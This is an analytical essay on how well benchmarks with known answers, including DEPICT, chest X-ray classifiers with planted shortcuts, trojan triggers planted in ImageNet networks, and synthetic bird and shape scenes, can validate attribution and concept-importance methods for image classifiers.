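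The concept detector's AUROC fell by at most 0.03 for any of the 15 concepts. The pictures contained the objects but lacked something else that the scene classifiers used. One possible explanation is that an estimate such as "0.7 couch" also reflects the rest of the room, which the generator has to fill in when a caption lists only objects.

A classifier seems to pass if its AUROC falls by no more than about 0.10, and a fixed limit like this is lenient towards weak classifiers. The AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.66 for the cultural scene classifier and from 0.89 to 0.76 for the transportation classifier. Both lost a third of their advantage over guessing, but only the cultural scene classifier fell by less than 0.10. For the shapes, the researchers accepted falls of up to 0.12. They also state that every AUROC for the shapes was above 0.88, but according to their supplement, a quarter of the 100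 classifiers scored 0.84 or lower on generated pictures.

### Two versions of the right answer

A bottleneck also allows a more direct comparison, because the experimenter can shuffle the concept estimates inside the network, without generating images, and measure the drop in AUROC. DEPICT's correlation with this reference was 0.98 for the shapes, 0.90 for the classifiers built around one concept and 0.49 for the ordinary scenes, where the interval again included zero (−0.01 to 0.79).

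On the shapes, the generator's results almost matched those of direct shuffling, with a correlation of 0.98. Most of the gap between its 0.92 correlation with the weights and a perfect 1 must therefore come from comparing weights with lost AUROC, which are different definitions of importance, rather than from errors in the pictures. Given these two correlations, the correlation between direct shuffling and the weights has to lie between about 0.82 and 0.98, so even flawless pictures would not have produced a 1.

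Negative weights can widen this gap. Shuffling a concept that counts strongly against "home" lowers AUROC about as much as shuffling one that counts equally strongly in favour, but if the known ranking keeps the minus sign, it puts the two at opposite ends. This couldn't happen with the shapes, whose weights were all positive, but a final layer trained on photographs can have negative weights.

Direct shuffling shares DEPICT's definition of importance, so it can check the pictures but not the definition.

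### Was the comparison with heatmaps fair?

GradCAM and LIME explain one image at a time and don't rank concepts. To get a ranking, Jabbour and colleagues turned each explanation into a mask of highlighted pixels and compared it with the outline of each object. They scored each comparison by intersection over union, the area shared by the mask and the object divided by the total area they cover. They then ranked the concepts by their average score over the test set.

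This score depends heavily on an object's size. Suppose the mask covers half of a picture and includes a couch that fills 30% of the picture and a remote control that fills 1%. The couch scores 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 and the remote control 0.01 / 0.50 = 0.02. The couch would rank first even if nearly all of the heatmap's intensity were on the remote control, because the mask records only whether a pixel is highlighted. For GradCAM, the researchers highlighted every pixel with a value above the lowest non-zero one, which discards most of the information in the heatmap.

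A second problem affects the shapes. The heatmaps explain the predicted class, and about half of the pictures are negative. All the weights are positive, so every visible shape in a negative picture counts against the prediction. A method that highlights evidence for the prediction therefore has nothing correct to highlight in those pictures.

LIME's correlation of 0.73 on the shapes shows that overlap can carry some information about order. But GradCAM's correlations near zero reflect this conversion more than its heatmaps. A fairer comparison would use the heat inside each outline, by sum and by mean, and explain the same class in every picture. DEPICT might still do better, since both it and the known ranking describe a whole dataset. It also needs no outlines or access to the classifier's internals, but it needs captions and a generator trained on similar images.

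### Age, sex and chest X-rays

The most practical experiment used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of about 240,000 frontal chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. Jabbour and colleagues trained three classifiers to detect pneumonia. In the training data for each, they made one patient property match the diagnosis perfectly: a body mass index (BMI) above 30, an age above 60, or being female. They then added these properties to the front of each report and generated X-rays from the text.

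| AUROC | BMI | Age | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Generated X-rays | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Generated, property shuffled | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Shuffling the planted property caused a large loss every time, and the classifiers worked well on generated X-rays. The independence check went less well, because shuffling age, BMI or sex also changed the detector's performance on other findings, especially lung opacity and lung lesions. Shuffling "age" may therefore have changed the lungs as well as the apparent age. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the classifiers rely on the three properties "in some way", either directly or through findings that go with them.

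That conclusion is reasonable, and weaker than what people usually conclude from a permutation score. When two features in a spreadsheet are correlated and the classifier uses only one, shuffling each column separately identifies the right one. An image generator may change both features at once, as in the earlier makeup edits, which removes this advantage where it matters most. The researchers in this experiment knew what they had planted, but a hospital checking a finished classifier would not have that knowledge and could not tell from the loss whether the classifier was estimating the patient's age or looking at the lungs.

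The generator also reproduced some findings poorly. For the classifier built around sex, the detector's AUROC for lung lesions was 0.95 on real X-rays and 0.64 on generated ones. The researchers argue that this does no harm, because a classifier that relied on lesions would have failed on the generated X-rays. But a classifier that can use either lesions or sex would still succeed by using sex.

The losses can't be used to rank the three properties, because each loss comes from a different classifier. The sizes of the BMI and age losses are also somewhat uncertain, because the supplement gives the figures for real and generated X-rays with BMI and age swapped. If the supplement is right, the loss from shuffling BMI would be 0.15, not 0.27, and the loss from shuffling age would be 0.37, not 0.26.

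### Finding a planted trigger

A trojan is a fault that someone deliberately plants in a network so that a particular trigger in a picture produces a particular wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans, including one that made the network answer "bullfrog" when the picture contained a smiley emoji. They asked whether tools for interpreting networks could help people find the trojans.

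For attribution methods, they used only triggers made by pasting small pictures into larger ones. They added a patch 64 pixels wide to one in every 3,000 training images, at a random position, and changed the label. They varied the patch's colours and blurred its edges so that the network couldn't just learn to detect a sharp outline. After two rounds of further training, the four patch triggers worked on 92% to 98% of test images, and the network's accuracy on clean images had fallen by 2.9 percentage points.

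The researchers then ran 16 attribution tools on 100 pictures with triggers, for a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. They calculated the correlation between each heatmap and a map with 1 for every pixel of the trigger patch and 0 elsewhere. They also tested an edge detector for comparison.

Occlusion was the only tool that consistently beat the edge detector. LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation, Shapley value sampling and a plain gradient map beat it slightly on average, and the other ten tools did not. The tools that perturb the image did better than the 16 tools as a whole, with five of the six beating the edge detector on average. The exception was KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of masks.

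The scoring favours methods that highlight the whole square patch. A patch of this size covers about 8% of a 224 × 224 image. If a heatmap evenly highlights a tenth of the patch (perhaps the smiley's eyes and mouth) and nothing else, its correlation with the known map is only 0.30, even though every highlighted pixel belongs to the trigger and the network may depend only on those pixels. Occlusion tends to highlight a compact blob, so it has an advantage when the known map is a square. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion handles small features, large features and sets of features poorly.

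The benchmark also tests whether a tool locates the trigger, not whether it ranks features correctly. Each image has one trigger, and the known map gives all the trigger's pixels the same value and every other pixel zero. A tool could find the trigger every time and still misrank the importance of the beak, wings and tail in an ordinary image of a bird.

### Scenes made by computer

*FunnyBirds*, by Hesse and colleagues, provides bird scenes from which a part can be removed cleanly, but it doesn't fix the importance ranking in advance. The designers decide which parts define a species, and the classifier may learn to use only some of them. The "known" importance of a part is the measured effect of removing it, so the scenes are a good standard for judging attribution methods but can't validate one-at-a-time removal itself.

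Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, kept this definition and simplified the pictures. They turned the birds into white silhouettes on black and dropped three of the 50 species, which differed from others only in colour. Removing a part then just means setting its pixels to black. They compared six attribution methods with the measured importance of the parts, using three scores:

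- **Overlap** is the amount of importance that the two maps place on the same pixels. A perfect map gets 1.
- **Separation** is how reliably a map gives important pixels higher values than randomly chosen ones. Guessing gets 0.5.
- **Divergence** is a measure of how far one distribution of importance is from the other. Low is good.

| Method | Overlap | Separation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
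| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME ranks last on overlap and first on the other two scores. Its segments follow the bird's outline, so it assigns almost no importance to the empty background. This is enough for a good separation score, even if LIME divides the importance wrongly among the wings, beak and tail. Overlap depends on that division but also on the size of each part, because every pixel of a part carries the part's importance and a wing has many more pixels than a beak. None of the three scores directly measures whether the parts are ranked correctly, as the Spearman correlation in *FunnyBirds* does.

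Some of the low scores may also be due to the methods' settings. RISE ran with 600 masks that each kept about a tenth of the image, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues used thousands of masks that each kept half. KernelSHAP had only 25 samples. Both might have scored higher with more masks or samples, so the table is weak evidence about what these methods can achieve.

An experiment on numerical data in the same paper shows how much a method's score can depend on the definition of the right answer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined a feature's importance as the change in output when the feature falls by one step out of 100. The plain gradient, which suits such small steps, scored 0.980 for overlap, and no other method scored above 0.784. Integrated Gradients scored 0.642, but it measures importance relative to a baseline, here zero, and may have done that accurately.

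In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes drew on the same backgrounds, and the test backgrounds did not appear in training. Because the background gives no clue to the class, a network that is right about 99% of the time, as all four of theirs were, must be using the shape.

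That argument is sound for the shape as a whole, but it doesn't show that the network uses every pixel of the shape equally, which the known map assumes. Three corners are enough to recognise a triangle, and the background visible inside an empty circle distinguishes it from a filled one. A heatmap that highlighted only the triangle's corners would score lower against the known map, even if it were faithful to the network.

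Domeniconi and colleagues used their shapes mainly to judge the tests that don't need a known answer. They ran ten attribution methods, scored every heatmap with each test, and checked which test agreed best with the known maps. Average Drop agreed least. This widely used test multiplies the picture by the heatmap and records how much the class probability falls. A heatmap can also easily score well on it without showing which pixels matter. On ImageNet photographs, a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well as real attribution methods.

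The best agreement came from ARCC, a score the researchers designed themselves. It combines a removal test, a penalty for highlighting too much, and a measure of whether the heatmap stays the same when the network is given only the highlighted content. The penalty suits this dataset, which includes very small shapes by design. On the *FunnyBirds* scenes, ARCC did no better than the removal test alone. Agreement with a known answer can therefore depend on whether the test favors a property of the dataset, in this case small regions.

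### From built-in answers to ordinary classifiers

A classifier may not use every feature that predicts the label in its training data. *Feature salience* (2026) describes an experiment with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. The researchers put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. A classifier could be right 80% of the time using the watermark alone, but the animal's shape can predict the label more accurately, and a network might learn mostly the shape. A ranking that put the watermark low would then describe the network correctly but be counted as wrong if the expected ranking put the watermark high. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features that predict the label from those the network uses, and judge explanations by the latter.

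A classifier can also use a feature that predicts nothing. Suppose a watermark brightens both an animal's ears and a patch of sky by 0.2. A classifier that relies on the true brightness of the ears can measure the watermark in the sky and subtract it. Removing the watermark from the sky alone then changes the score, although the watermark carries no information about the species. *Feature salience* raises this possibility for a second dataset, in which half of the cats and half of the dogs had the watermark. This dataset is a useful control because, if a method highlights the watermark just as strongly when it does not predict the species, highlighting it in the biased classifier is not evidence that the method found the bias. The paper concludes that salience, not task-informativeness, drives explanations.

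Researchers can answer this objection by checking what the classifier learned before using it to test a ranking method. Penzel and Denzler did this with real photographs of cats and dogs whose colours went against the planted pattern. Such a check supports testing whether a method ranks the right feature first, but not whether its whole ranking is correct.

Reading the weights of a bottleneck model avoids that problem, but the weights apply to the network's estimates, not to the objects themselves. Suppose a score is 2 × the "tv" estimate + 1 × the "couch" estimate, and the two estimates vary equally. Adding a television to the picture raises the television estimate by 0.5, so the score rises by 1.0. Adding a couch raises the couch estimate by 0.8 and also raises the television estimate by 0.3, because televisions are common in rooms with couches. The score then rises by 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4.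 The couch has the larger effect, even though the weights rank the television first. Comparing a perturbation method's ranking with the weights would therefore count it as wrong for correctly ranking the couch first.

Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn planted features, or trojans, as particularly strong associations, so they may also be much easier to find than ordinary faults. Their own triggers varied in strength. The natural triggers, which they made by relabelling photographs that happened to contain a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut, worked only 31% to 43% of the time, and the test of attribution methods didn't include them.

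DEPICT's correlations fall from 0.92 to 0.73 to 0.35 as the classifiers become more ordinary. This is consistent with the worry that success with strong features doesn't carry over to more ordinary classifiers, but it isn't proof, because other things changed too. The photographs are harder to generate than coloured shapes, there are 15 concepts instead of six, and the number of classifiers falls from 100 to six.

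Ordinary classifiers also lack a complete list of concepts. A bottleneck guarantees one because only listed concepts can reach the final layer, but a network trained in the usual way can respond to lighting, texture or a hospital's scanner even if they are not listed. If an unlisted feature changes along with a listed one, as the lung findings did with age, the analysis attributes the unlisted feature's effect to the listed one.

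Jabbour and colleagues partly address this objection by also training versions of the home-or-hotel classifiers without a bottleneck. In the three they picked at random, DEPICT clearly ranked the planted concept first. The method can therefore find a dominant concept in a network that could use any information in the image. An incomplete list of features also doesn't affect the order of those on it, as long as each edit changes only the feature it is meant to change.

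Tests with built-in answers are more useful for rejecting a method than for approving one. If a method can't find a single strong feature that the experimenter put there, nobody should trust it to find weak ones. Even a rejection can be mistaken, because GradCAM's failure on the shapes may come from the overlap score, and some of the tools that did worse than the edge detector may have highlighted the right part of the trigger.

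A closer test would be to plant several features of different strengths in a copy of the classifier being explained. This seems feasible, since Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in one ImageNet network with only a small loss of accuracy. If three triggers work on 90%, 60% and 30% of pictures, a sound method should rank them in that order when it is run on the copy with the same photographs and editing tools as in the real analysis. Planting the features requires further training, which alters the copy, and the order of the original features would remain unknown. But the experimenter would learn how large a difference in strength the method can detect, and could treat smaller gaps in the real ranking as unresolved.
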